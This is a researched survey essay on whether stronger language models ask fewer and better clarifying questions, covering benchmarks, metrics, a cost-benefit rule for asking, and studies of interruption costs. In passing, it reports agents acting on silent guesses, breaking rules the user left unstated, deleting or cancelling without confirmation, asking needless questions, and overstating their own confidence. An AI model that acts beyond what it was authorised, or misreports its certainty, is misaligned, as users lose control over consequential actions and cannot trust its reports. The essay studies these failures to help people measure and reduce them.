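# Do more capable language models ask fewer and better-targeted clarifying questions?

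## Clarifying questions, and how they are tested

An assistant asks a clarifying question to learn what the user meant or to get something the request left out. Language models can ask such questions in chat, but many now also work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a calendar, a file store or an email account. A user who gets a wrong answer in chat can say so in the next message, whereas an agent that guesses wrong may affect other people, for example by emailing them, before the user finds out.

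*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the request "Send the report to the team" as a case of missing context, because the user hasn't specified which team or whether to use email or chat. An assistant can ask. It can guess silently, send the report to the team the user wrote to last, and tell the user it has been sent. It can guess and state its assumption that "the team" means the five people on the project's mailing list. Or it can look for the answer in the notes of this morning's meeting, which may list who should get the report.

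An agent can look things up without troubling the user, but this does not always settle the matter. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent may act once each claim behind the act has one of three supports: the agent has seen that the claim holds, the user has said that it holds, or the agent has disclosed its doubt while the user can still undo the act. An agent that acts without any of these over-reaches. In the paper's example, a user wants to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search displays one reservation but reports two matches. An agent that cancels the displayed one is guessing. It could open the other record first, but if both fit the name equally well, it still has to ask.

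They also prove a simple bound that bears on whether stronger models will stop needing to ask. If every lookup available to an agent returns the same results whether one reservation fits the request or two do, then any agent, however capable, acts before asking its first question equally often in both cases.

Stating an assumption gives the user a chance to object, but it does not make the guess any better. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions to three research agents (systems that search the web and write a long cited answer). They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption, or answered with no sign of having noticed a gap. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers where the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. The researchers suggest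 this is likely because agents mention a gap mainly when it is serious. When "a fungus" replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* in one question, the agent openly chose to cover two kinds of organism, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

The number of clarifying questions cannot show by itself whether stronger models are getting better at asking them. The number can fall because a model works out more of what people mean, looks more things up, or guesses more, and a fall is good only if errors do not rise with it. Each question defers to the person by leaving a decision with them, but it also takes their time and attention. If stronger models reach the same results with fewer questions, deference takes less time and attention per task and is easier to keep up. If they merely guess more, people save time, but the model makes decisions that they would otherwise have made.

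### Missing facts and missing permission

An ambiguous request has several reasonable readings, each leading to a different answer. An underspecified request lacks information that the assistant needs to carry it out as the user wants. "Send the report to the team" is ambiguous if the user belongs to two teams, and underspecified if there is no information about how the team receives its reports. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It treats a request as ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user means, and as underspecified when the problem is clear but some of its facts are missing. However, researchers use the terms loosely. For example, *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) classifies a request to return "the shirt I bought last week" as underspecified when the user bought several.

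Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote six defective versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal. They succeeded in 27.8% of runs with ambiguous context and 19.4% with missing context. Constraints were rules such as which files the agent must not open, and success required both finishing the work and obeying the rule. When the request omitted the rule, agents finished the work as often as they did with complete instructions, but broke the rule so regularly that no run succeeded. The agents got no replies to their questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. That explains part of the drop in success for goals but hardly any of the drop for constraints, where agents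 seldom asked.

Asking for permission is different from asking for clarification. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contrasts "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" with "May I permanently delete this file?" An agent can know every fact and still need permission. If a user asks it to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, it can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the file can be restored for 30 days. It should check before deleting the thumbnail permanently, even though there is no doubt about which file it is. Nor does a user give permission just by supplying a fact. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies this to a customer-service agent. A customer who gives a reason for cancelling has not yet authorised the cancellation, so the system displays the exact action and waits for a confirmation that covers one execution.

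Counting requests for information and requests for permission together can make a comparison misleading. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, agents asked something in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review an action first, and in 16% of those where the user told the agent to go ahead. Most of those questions were requests for confirmation. The difference shows that agents follow an instruction to check in, but it is little evidence of whether they notice missing information. Huang, Li and colleagues count both kinds of request together, so their ask rates don't distinguish between them.

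### Taking information away

Most tests of clarification start with a task that models can solve when the request is complete. Researchers remove some of the information, give the model a way to ask for it, and compare success with and without asking. The complete version provides the right answer and shows that a later failure comes from the missing information rather than the difficulty of the task.

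In the version by Pu and colleagues, a language model splits each request into small pieces of information and rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on how harmful its loss would be (criticality) and how easily an agent could infer it (guessability). The pipeline first removes the pieces with the highest value of criticality × (1 − guessability). A vital file name scores 1 if nobody could guess it and 0.5 if the rest of the request partly reveals it. The pipeline can delete a piece or replace it with a vague phrase such as "the file".

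Agents then attempt the incomplete task several times without help. If every attempt fails, and in different ways, the missing information counts as critical to the outcome. If some attempts succeed and the end results differ, the gap counts as divergent, and if every attempt succeeds, it counts as benign. Cases are discarded if the removal leaves a different but complete request, such as "Find me all users" in place of a request for users aged 18 to 34. Keeping some benign cases is useful because they show whether a model asks unnecessary questions.

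The user in these tests is usually simulated by a second language model that has the missing information. Pu and colleagues instruct theirs to answer questions about the removed information and otherwise to tell the agent to use its best judgment. Chen and colleagues give theirs a list of question-and-answer pairs and have it match each incoming question to the list. They checked 312 of its replies and found four wrong. Unlike real people, a simulated user is always available and answers consistently, however many questions the agent asks.

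Some gaps in the information a model needs become apparent only after it starts a task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, plant three to five such gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. They keep a task only if reference models solve it at most 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model comes close to 90% when given all the missing information. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the planted gaps when it could explore the database and about 11% when it had only the written request, so a test that judges a model on its first reply would miss most of the questions it asks.

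Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agent completed 12.8% of tasks when the user refused to answer questions, about 42% when it had to obtain the missing facts by asking, and 78.1% when the prompt included all of them from the start. Asking therefore achieved somewhat less than half of the improvement that came from having the facts at the start.

AM-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, records whether an agent asked a question, without using a simulated user to answer it. If the agent asked, the benchmark replaces the result of that run with the same system's average on the complete version of the task. This avoids any quirks of an artificial user, but it scores every question, however vague, as if the agent had received a full answer and used it perfectly, so the resulting gains are probably too high.

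### Why one score will not do

The simplest measure is the ask rate, the share of runs in which the model asks the user at least one question. It doesn't reflect what the model asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, far more often than Claude, but succeeded in 3%, compared with Claude's 11%. The paper notes that other differences between the models may account for this. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

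A model over-asks when it asks a question whose answer would not improve the result, and under-asks when it guesses although an answer would help. Its ask rate alone doesn't show how often it makes either error. A model can reduce one error by making more of the other, so a fair test needs clear requests as well as defective ones. *When and What to Ask* (2026) therefore reports both how often a model asks on vague tasks and how often it answers clear tasks directly. A model that always asks scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. A model can also make both errors. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details an agent could find in the user's history from those only the user knows. The best agent obtained 44.3% of what it needed to ask for, and only 60% to 77% of the questions agents asked were necessary.

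Trinh and colleagues fold the two errors into one number, Ask-F1. Recall is the share of planted gaps that the model's questions resolve; precision is the share of its questions that hit a gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks fifty questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

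Gain per question is the improvement in task success from being able to ask, divided by the number of questions, which is closer to what a user cares about. A model that gains 30 percentage points over a whole test and asks 200 questions scores 0.15 points per question. The figure shrinks as the test grows, so it can only compare models on the same tasks. It also overrates a model that asks about one obvious gap and guesses at the rest, and it can underrate a model that guesses well. On a set of software repairs in LHAW, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score without asking and gained nothing from asking.

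A model can reach the right answer by a lucky guess as well as by asking a question, and final success does not distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues, in their study of multi-turn questioning, cite a medical test in which a mid-sized model answers 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information alone. Final success also doesn't show how much questioning the model needed. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out which of several meanings a user had in mind. K2-Think V2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash (with its reasoning mode off) both succeeded about 75% of the time, but K2-Think took 4.1 turns of questioning on average and DeepSeek took 1.2.

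### What "more capable" means

Researchers use "more capable" in at least four ways. The model may be larger than another in the same family, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro is larger than V4 Flash. It may be newer. It may be the same model with more reasoning, meaning that it writes more text to work through the problem before acting. Or it may score higher on tasks with complete instructions.

Zhao and colleagues find that newer models and models that reason more do better. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened a second record when the search count showed that one existed, and raising the reasoning effort of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, increased its rate of opening that record from under 10% to over 90%. Performance on tasks with complete instructions is a poorer guide to how well models handle missing information. In AM-Bench, the two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second of five models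 when instructions were complete, but fourth and fifth when information was missing. The ranking stays the same after adding the paper's estimate of how much answers would have helped, so the lack of replies does not seem to explain the drop.

Comparing models from different companies mixes the effects of capability and company policy. On the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86% and 91% with full information, yet GPT-5.4 asked about 23% of the gaps and Claude asked about 61%. The five-point difference in ability is unlikely to explain so large a difference in asking. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions and to ask where appropriate, so that "clean up my desktop" does not end with every file deleted. For routine work, its advice to developers favors fewer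 questions. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* recommends making reasonable, reversible assumptions and stating them openly, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* offers a sample instruction that forbids the agent to ask the human to clarify assumptions. Adding that instruction to a prompt will lower the ask rate without any change in the model.

How often an agent asks clarifying questions also depends on its harness, the program that controls what the model reads and runs its tools. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Ask rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw.

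The most informative comparison is therefore between models from the same family, run in the same harness with the same prompt. The two models share much of their training data and most of their developer's aims, though a company may still tune its small model differently from its large one. Results for such pairs on AM-Bench are mixed. When information was missing, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than the lighter Luna (17.0% against 13.6%), but DeepSeek's V4 Pro succeeded less often than the smaller V4 Flash (19.5% against 24.8%). The five-minute limit on each run may have hurt Pro, which also came last of the five models when no information was missing.

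## When a question is worth the user's time

Suppose a user who belongs to two teams tells an assistant to send a report to "the team". Whether the assistant should ask which team depends on how likely its best guess is to be right, and on whether a wrong guess would cause more trouble than the question. If the guess is right with probability p and a wrong guess loses the user L minutes, guessing loses the user (1 − p)L minutes on average.

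Asking costs the user an interruption, c, every time. It may also fail to settle the matter, since the user may answer carelessly or the assistant may misread the answer. If r is the probability that the reply leads to the right result, asking costs c + (1 − r)L on average. That is less than the cost of guessing when

(r − p)L > c

The left side is the value of the question, the loss that the answer prevents on average. If the reply is perfect, r is 1, and the assistant should ask whenever p is below 1 − c/L.

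If a question takes three minutes and a misdirected report takes 30 minutes to fix, the threshold is 1 − 3/30 = 0.9, so an assistant should ask when its guess is less than 90% likely to be right. An assistant that guesses right 80% of the time should ask, because guessing wastes six minutes on average. A better model that guesses right 95% of the time should not ask, because guessing wastes only a minute and a half on average. But if the report lists everyone's salary, a mistake might take 300 minutes to fix. The threshold then rises to 0.99, and even the better model should ask, because guessing would waste 15 minutes on average.

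The assistant has to act on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates 0.95 when the true value is 0.8, and a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes of the user's time. The assistant won't ask, and over 100 such requests the user avoids 300 minutes of questions but loses 600 minutes to wrong guesses. The same overconfidence does no harm in the salary case, because 0.95 is still below the 0.99 threshold and the assistant asks anyway. If it estimated 0.995 there, it would guess, and with a true value of 0.8 the user would lose an average of 60 minutes to avoid a three-minute question.

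Questions are less worthwhile when replies are imperfect. If the model would be right 90% of the time after a reply (r = 0.9) and 80% of the time without asking (p = 0.8), a question about a 30-minute mistake saves three minutes on average, barely more than the time it takes. If r is lower than p, asking does harm on average even if the question takes no time.

*Value of Information* (2026), a framework for communication between people and agents, uses the same comparison, subtracting a communication penalty from the value of each candidate question. The penalty grows in proportion to the amount of questioning, a simplification the paper adopts because modelling people's mental load accurately is still an open research problem. Ta and colleagues penalize every token (roughly, every word) the assistant writes. Besides interruption and delay, Pu and colleagues list loss of the user's trust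 as a drawback of asking too many questions.

Besides acting or asking, a system can sometimes do nothing. In lecture slides for a course on interaction design, Mutlu describes an analysis by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz in which two probability thresholds separate acting, asking and doing nothing. Doing nothing makes most sense for software that offers help without being asked, because once a user has made a request, doing nothing usually leaves it unfulfilled.

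### What an interruption costs

Most of what researchers know about c comes from studies of office work that predate today's assistants. The psychologist Gloria Mark told Gallup that people who resumed interrupted work on the same day did so after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average, with about two other tasks in between (1.92 in slides by Mark, 2008). Much of that time was therefore spent on other work, though people often quote 23 minutes as the time it takes to regain focus after an interruption.

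Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) report a similar figure in *No Task Left Behind?*. Observers followed 24 analysts, developers and managers at a financial services contractor for more than 700 hours, timing each activity to the second. The workers resumed 77% of interrupted work the same day, after 25 minutes and 26 seconds on average. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, so individual cases often differed greatly from the average. Workers found interruptions about their current work helpful and interruptions about other work disruptive. A question that an assistant asks while the user is still thinking about the request should therefore be less disruptive than the same question an hour later.

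Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After turning to an email alert, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes away from their main task, then about 16 minutes more getting back to where they had been. For instant messages, these times were eight minutes and 11 to 12 minutes. After 27% of alerts, people spent more than two hours away from the window they had been using. But they also opened and sent other email during these breaks, and they often switched tasks without any alert, so these times overstate the delay caused by the alert itself.

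In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people answered batches of 12 emails in the role of a personnel manager, while a "supervisor" interrupted some batches about every two minutes by phone or instant message. Excluding the interruptions themselves, people took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote slightly shorter emails. Their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5, so measuring c in minutes would have missed most of the harm.

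Another experiment seems to conflict with that result. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University found that even a five-second interruption slowed people's next step in a seven-step computer task, according to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009). Both results can be true if people lose time just after an interruption and then hurry to make it up, which Mark and her co-authors suggest as one explanation of their own result.

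Three minutes is thus a reasonable guess for the worked example. How much the guess matters depends on how much time a mistake would waste. If c could be anything from half a minute to 25 minutes, the threshold for a 30-minute mistake ranges from 0.17 to 0.98, and a designer could justify almost any policy. For a 300-minute mistake, the same range of c puts the threshold between 0.92 and 0.998, so an assistant should ask unless it is very sure.

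There is some direct evidence on questions from AI agents. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, with a language model scoring the last two. Two annotators then compared 60 pairs of simulated conversations that had equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher total score more tiring 75% of the time. The score for whether the questions were worth asking predicted their judgments nearly as well alone (73.6%), while the questions' length predicted them little better than chance (56.7%). A pointless question seems to burden the user more than a useful one of the same length, so a model that asks better questions may lower c as well as raise r. However, the annotators were reading transcripts and had no work of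 their own for the agent to interrupt.

### Estimating how much an answer would help

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, divide clarification into three steps and concentrate on the first: deciding whether to ask, choosing the question, and using the reply. Many earlier studies only had models classify requests as ambiguous or not, but some ambiguous requests need no question. For example, "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it rarely does.

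A model also needs to know why its answer may be wrong. If a user asks who won the US Open, the model may answer incorrectly because it doesn't know whether the user means the men's or the women's event, or because it doesn't know who won either event. A clarifying question helps only with the first problem. In the rule, doubt about the user's meaning lowers p but leaves r high, while ignorance of the subject lowers both.

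IntentSim is designed to measure only uncertainty about what the user means. The model first writes a clarifying question, then generates ten possible user answers. A second, smaller model groups answers that mean the same thing. The method treats each group's share of the answers as the probability of that meaning and computes the entropy, a measure of spread that is zero if all the answers agree. In one example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" and asks what kind of trunk it is. If 60% of the simulated answers describe the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of one bit for two meanings. With an 80–20 split, it falls to 0.72 bits.

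Zhang and Choi tested IntentSim by letting a system ask about only a fixed share of requests, those with the highest scores. Choosing 10% of requests at random would capture 10% of the improvement available from clarifying all of them. Choosing 10% with IntentSim captured between 6% and 24% across six combinations of model and task, and beat random choice in five. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Choi (2023) wrote that the system doubled the gain from random choice at 10%, but only one of the six combinations reached double. When the system could ask about 30% of requests, IntentSim did worse than random choice would have in three of the six.

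The paper also reports the probability that a request which would benefit from clarification gets a higher score than one which would not. Random scoring would give 0.5. IntentSim scored between 0.50 and 0.63, yet was still the best of the four methods in four of the six combinations. The larger of two LLaMA-2 models scored higher than the smaller one on both tasks they shared, with 0.57 against 0.50 in question answering and 0.54 against 0.53 in judging whether one sentence follows from another. These models and GPT-3, the third one tested, are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the difficulty of telling the two kinds of doubt apart is more general.

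In the experiments, accuracy after clarification (r) also sometimes fell below accuracy without it (p). When GPT-3 received a clarifying question and its answer, its accuracy at choosing between two translations rose from 50% to 86%. The two LLaMA-2 chat models fell from 50% to 43% and 41%, probably because their training data contained too little text in other languages. All three models received the same questions and answers, written by another model that could see the possible meanings, so poor questions cannot explain the difference. In question answering, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 52% to 62%. With that gain, and at three minutes a question, asking about every request would save time only if a wrong answer wasted more than 30 minutes.

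Entropy also leaves out L. This hardly matters in a quiz, where all wrong answers are equally bad. But an agent that is fairly unsure which font the user wants and nearly sure which customer should get a refund may still do better to ask about the refund, because refunding the wrong customer would be a worse mistake.

### A limited number of questions

Designers can also cap the number of questions, so that a model only has to choose the most valuable ones. Zhang and colleagues tested caps of one, two and three questions per task with eight models in simulated customer service. A cap of one question reduced the burden on users by 73% but lowered the task score by 7.1 points from an uncapped average of 49.4. The reductions were 52% and 4.0 points with two questions, and 36% and 2.8 points with three. Capped agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but they would have earned much of that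 without asking anything. They kept only 49% of the improvement that came from asking when limited to one question, 71% with two and 80% with three.

Questions after the third added 1.8 points per unit of cost, about half the average for all questions. A cap of three questions is therefore better than no cap for a user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of cost.

The best cap on questions depended on the model. With a penalty of three points per unit, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with a cap of two or three, and the other five with a cap of one. On telephone-support tasks without a cap, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points, or about 20 per question. The much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points, or about one per question. The newer model asked fewer questions, but each was useful enough to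 justify a higher cap. General ability does not guarantee useful questions, however. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest score without asking questions but ranked sixth in points gained per unit.

The same study tested a version of the decision rule in which the agent estimates how much a question would tell it about the user's needs and asks only if the estimate passes a threshold. This did not reduce the burden on users. With three GPT models under the same cap, it led to less valuable questions than letting the model choose freely, and scores were 4.6 points lower at an equal burden on users. Even a sound rule can lead to bad decisions if the model badly estimates the quantities it compares.

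### Searching first, or asking early

So far the assistant has faced one choice at one moment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses an agent that can search existing records for the missing fact, work on other parts of the task, or send a question to a person who is only sometimes available. The analysis counts the burden of notifying the person separately from the time the person spends answering and the delay.

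An agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of searches have failed, and then ask, because each failure makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. In one example, the chance of success is 30% on the first search and 21% on the second. The agent should then ask at once if a notification is up to 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, after one failed search if it is three times as bad, and after three if it is eight times as bad. The agent can keep searching while it waits for a reply, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

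An agent can be right to ask sooner when it has other work to do. A purchasing agent that doesn't know the latest acceptable delivery date should look through old orders first if it has no other work left, but if it still has prices to compare, it may do better to ask immediately and compare them while it waits. In a numerical example, adding one unit of such work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent's ability to search stays the same. An agent may therefore ask more questions because it is using the waiting time well.

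When several agents put questions to the same person, answering one also delays the rest. Wang and his co-authors prove that no priority score computed for each task separately always picks the right question to answer first. An urgent question may need to be answered first when two are waiting but second when a third arrives, if its agent is likely to find the answer alone in the meantime. Their model assumes that agents know how likely they are to find an answer themselves and that people always answer correctly, but in practice agents have to estimate that likelihood and people can be wrong.

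### What should change as models improve

If the stakes stay the same, a model that infers more of what people mean should ask fewer and better questions. Suppose a task has ten open choices, a wrong choice wastes 30 minutes, a question takes three minutes, and a reply always settles the choice correctly. Asking is then worthwhile when the model's chance of guessing right is below 90%. A weaker model guesses right 85% of the time on eight of the choices and 50% of the time on the other two, so it should ask about all ten. A stronger model guesses right 95% of the time on the eight but still only 50% of the time on the other two, which depend on preferences the user has never expressed, so it should ask only about those two.

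| Model and policy | Questions | Minutes spent on questions | Average minutes lost to wrong guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, asks about all ten | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Stronger model, asks about the two hard choices | 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Stronger model, guesses everything | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 |

The stronger model saves the user time if it drops the eight least valuable of the ten questions, which raises the average value of a question from 6.6 minutes to 15. If it drops all ten, the user is worse off than with the weaker model.

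Better searching, like better inference, reduces the need for questions, because a model that finds the answer in a file does not have to ask the user. Neither helps when the user has not yet decided or has never written the decision down.

Other improvements should lead to more questions. A model that is better at carrying out tasks makes better use of an answer, so r rises. Knowing what the user wants helps little if the model would fail the task anyway. On the simulated apps, getting answers raised GPT-5.5's success rate by about 29 percentage points, so its questions on a task were worth asking, on average, if their combined burden on the user was less than about 29% of the loss from failing the task.

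People also give stronger models longer and more important tasks. These tasks contain more open choices, and an early mistake can spoil hours of later work, so L grows. Longer tasks give an agent more to do while it waits for an answer, which favours asking early. They also give users time to turn to something else, which raises c and favours asking before they leave. A job with 50 open choices may well need more questions than one with five, but fewer per hour of work.

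As models improve, they could therefore ask questions more or less often, even if every model applied the rule perfectly. When a model asks less often, the errors to check are those on requests where it didn't ask. These errors should stay rare if the model understands more, and become more common if it is only more confident.

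## Recognising that a request is missing something

A model can decide whether to ask or guess only if it has noticed that the request leaves something open. Some gaps are easy to see, as when a user opens a conversation with "When did he land on the moon?" and doesn't say who "he" is. Other gaps take knowledge to spot. "Who played Annie?", an example from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses.

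Researchers have tried several ways to detect when a request is missing information. One is to ask the model whether the request is ambiguous. Another is to collect several answers to the same request and see whether they disagree. A third is to have an agent state, at each step of a task, how unsure it is about what the user wants.

### Asking the model for a verdict

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) gave GPT-3 models five sample questions, each followed by the words "This question is ambiguous" and the label true or false. They then added a new question with the label left blank and measured the probability that the model would fill in "True". A system can ask the user for clarification whenever that probability passes a chosen level.

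The main test used 200 pairs of trivia questions. Each pair contained an original question, such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?", and a version with a name or specific noun removed, such as "Where in England was she born?" By default, the better of the two models almost never asked for clarification and answered 34% of the mixed set correctly. It answered 53.5% correctly when it had to ask for clarification every time, and 54.8% when it asked only about questions it had classified as ambiguous. Asking selectively therefore avoided most of the unnecessary clarifying questions without reducing accuracy.

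These gaps were easy to spot because each left a pronoun with nothing to refer to. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents about 12,000 queries with a wider range of problems, such as words with two meanings, invented products, contradictory examples, and missing dates or places. Half of the test queries were ambiguous, so random guessing would be right half the time. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, averaged 54% accuracy across four styles of prompt. The open Llama 2 and Vicuna models scored between 46% and 52%, and most of them labelled nearly every query ambiguous.

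### Looking for disagreement

When a request is clear, different models tend to give answers that mean the same thing, and when it is vague their answers tend to diverge. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Five models from different developers each answer the request directly.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, as in IntentSim.
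3. If the entropy is at least 0.45, the request counts as unclear. When four models agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 (in natural logarithms, equivalent to 0.72 bits), so a single dissenter is enough.
4. A separate reasoning model reads the request and judges directly whether it lacks essential information.
5. If the two verdicts conflict, another model looks at the evidence for both and decides.

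The verdicts conflict on 37% of the CLAMBER queries, and on 28% and 47% of the requests in two other test sets. Each signal can fail in its own way. All five models may make the same assumption about a vague request, so their answers agree even though the request lacks something essential. They may also disagree about a clear request because some of them have the facts wrong. IntentSim was designed to avoid this second error by comparing possible user replies instead of answers.

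Running five different models flagged more requests as needing clarification than sampling one model five times, though it would cost more. On a set of vague instructions where 88% needed clarification, the five models flagged 73% of requests and the single model flagged 34%. On CLAMBER, where half need it, the figures were 61% and 31%. Yang and colleagues observe that a single model tends to repeat the same interpretation, even when they raise the randomness of its output. A model that gives consistent answers may therefore be repeating the same guess, and if stronger models are more consistent, their consistency will be a worse guide to whether a request was clear.

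The full procedure was right on 60% of the CLAMBER queries, slightly less than the 62% that one mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, got right on its own. Because the procedure can take seven model calls to judge one request, Yang and colleagues use it mainly to label examples for training a small model.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure which to buy because the shop sells 40 similar ones, or because the user never mentioned a size. It should keep comparing shirts in the first case and ask the user in the second. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these cases, so *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report two numbers.

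At every step, the agent reasons about the situation and then rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1. A rating of 0 means the request specifies everything relevant, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they haven't stated, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent explains this rating, chooses an action, and rates its confidence that the action will bring the task closer to completion. If the request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask the user for clarification instead of acting. Both ratings and their explanations stay in the agent's history, so it can take them into account in later steps.

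Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and simulated household chores, after removing details such as colour or the object to be moved from half of the requests. He scored each by F1, calculated like Ask-F1 but over whole requests instead of individual gaps. The average F1 was 0.46 on shopping and 0.68 on chores, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that gave only one confidence score. Some of this gain may have come from the wording of the prompt. The new prompt tells the agent to be meticulous about anything left open and requires it to ask above the threshold, whereas the older one only tells it to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous.

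The results also depended heavily on the task. On the chores, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests and hardly ever on complete ones. On the shopping tasks, it asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests, and nearly three quarters of the requests it asked about were complete, a higher share than if it had asked at random. With the same prompt, GLM-4.7, an open model, asked about 83% of the incomplete shopping requests.

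A designer also cannot treat the ratings as probabilities. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete chores that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. Its stated confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. An agent that used such a number as p (its chance of guessing right) in the rule for deciding whether to ask would guess far too often.

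The extra self-assessment also slightly lowered task success, which averaged 28.6% with one confidence score and 27.0% with the two ratings across all five models and five benchmarks. In the runs that failed only with the two ratings, Matsnev found that agents wrote at length about whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action.

### Recognising a gap and answering anyway

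Su and Cardie compared how models judge a question's ambiguity with how they respond when asked to answer it. They took 1,000 real search questions from the AmbigQA dataset, of which human annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. In one run, they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous. In the other, they asked the same models to answer it, and a separate model recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

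The models date from 2023 to 2025. The paper's main text lists the two Claude models as version 3.5, but a table in its appendix lists them as version 4.5. The third-to-last column in the table below averages each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would score 50%.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Average correct | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
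|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 62% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 60% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 59% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 56% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 55% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 52% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 62% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
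| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 63% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer the same questions, seven models gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and the other three did so 86% to 93% of the time. None asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Su and Cardie attribute this mainly to training that rewards answers more than questions.

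The high recognition rates are less impressive given how often models also called clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. GPT-4o still called 65% of questions ambiguous after human annotators had rewritten them to have only one reading. GPT-4, by contrast, called almost every question clear. Some of these mistakes are understandable, because the ambiguities in AmbigQA can be subtle, and many become apparent only after reading the relevant Wikipedia pages.

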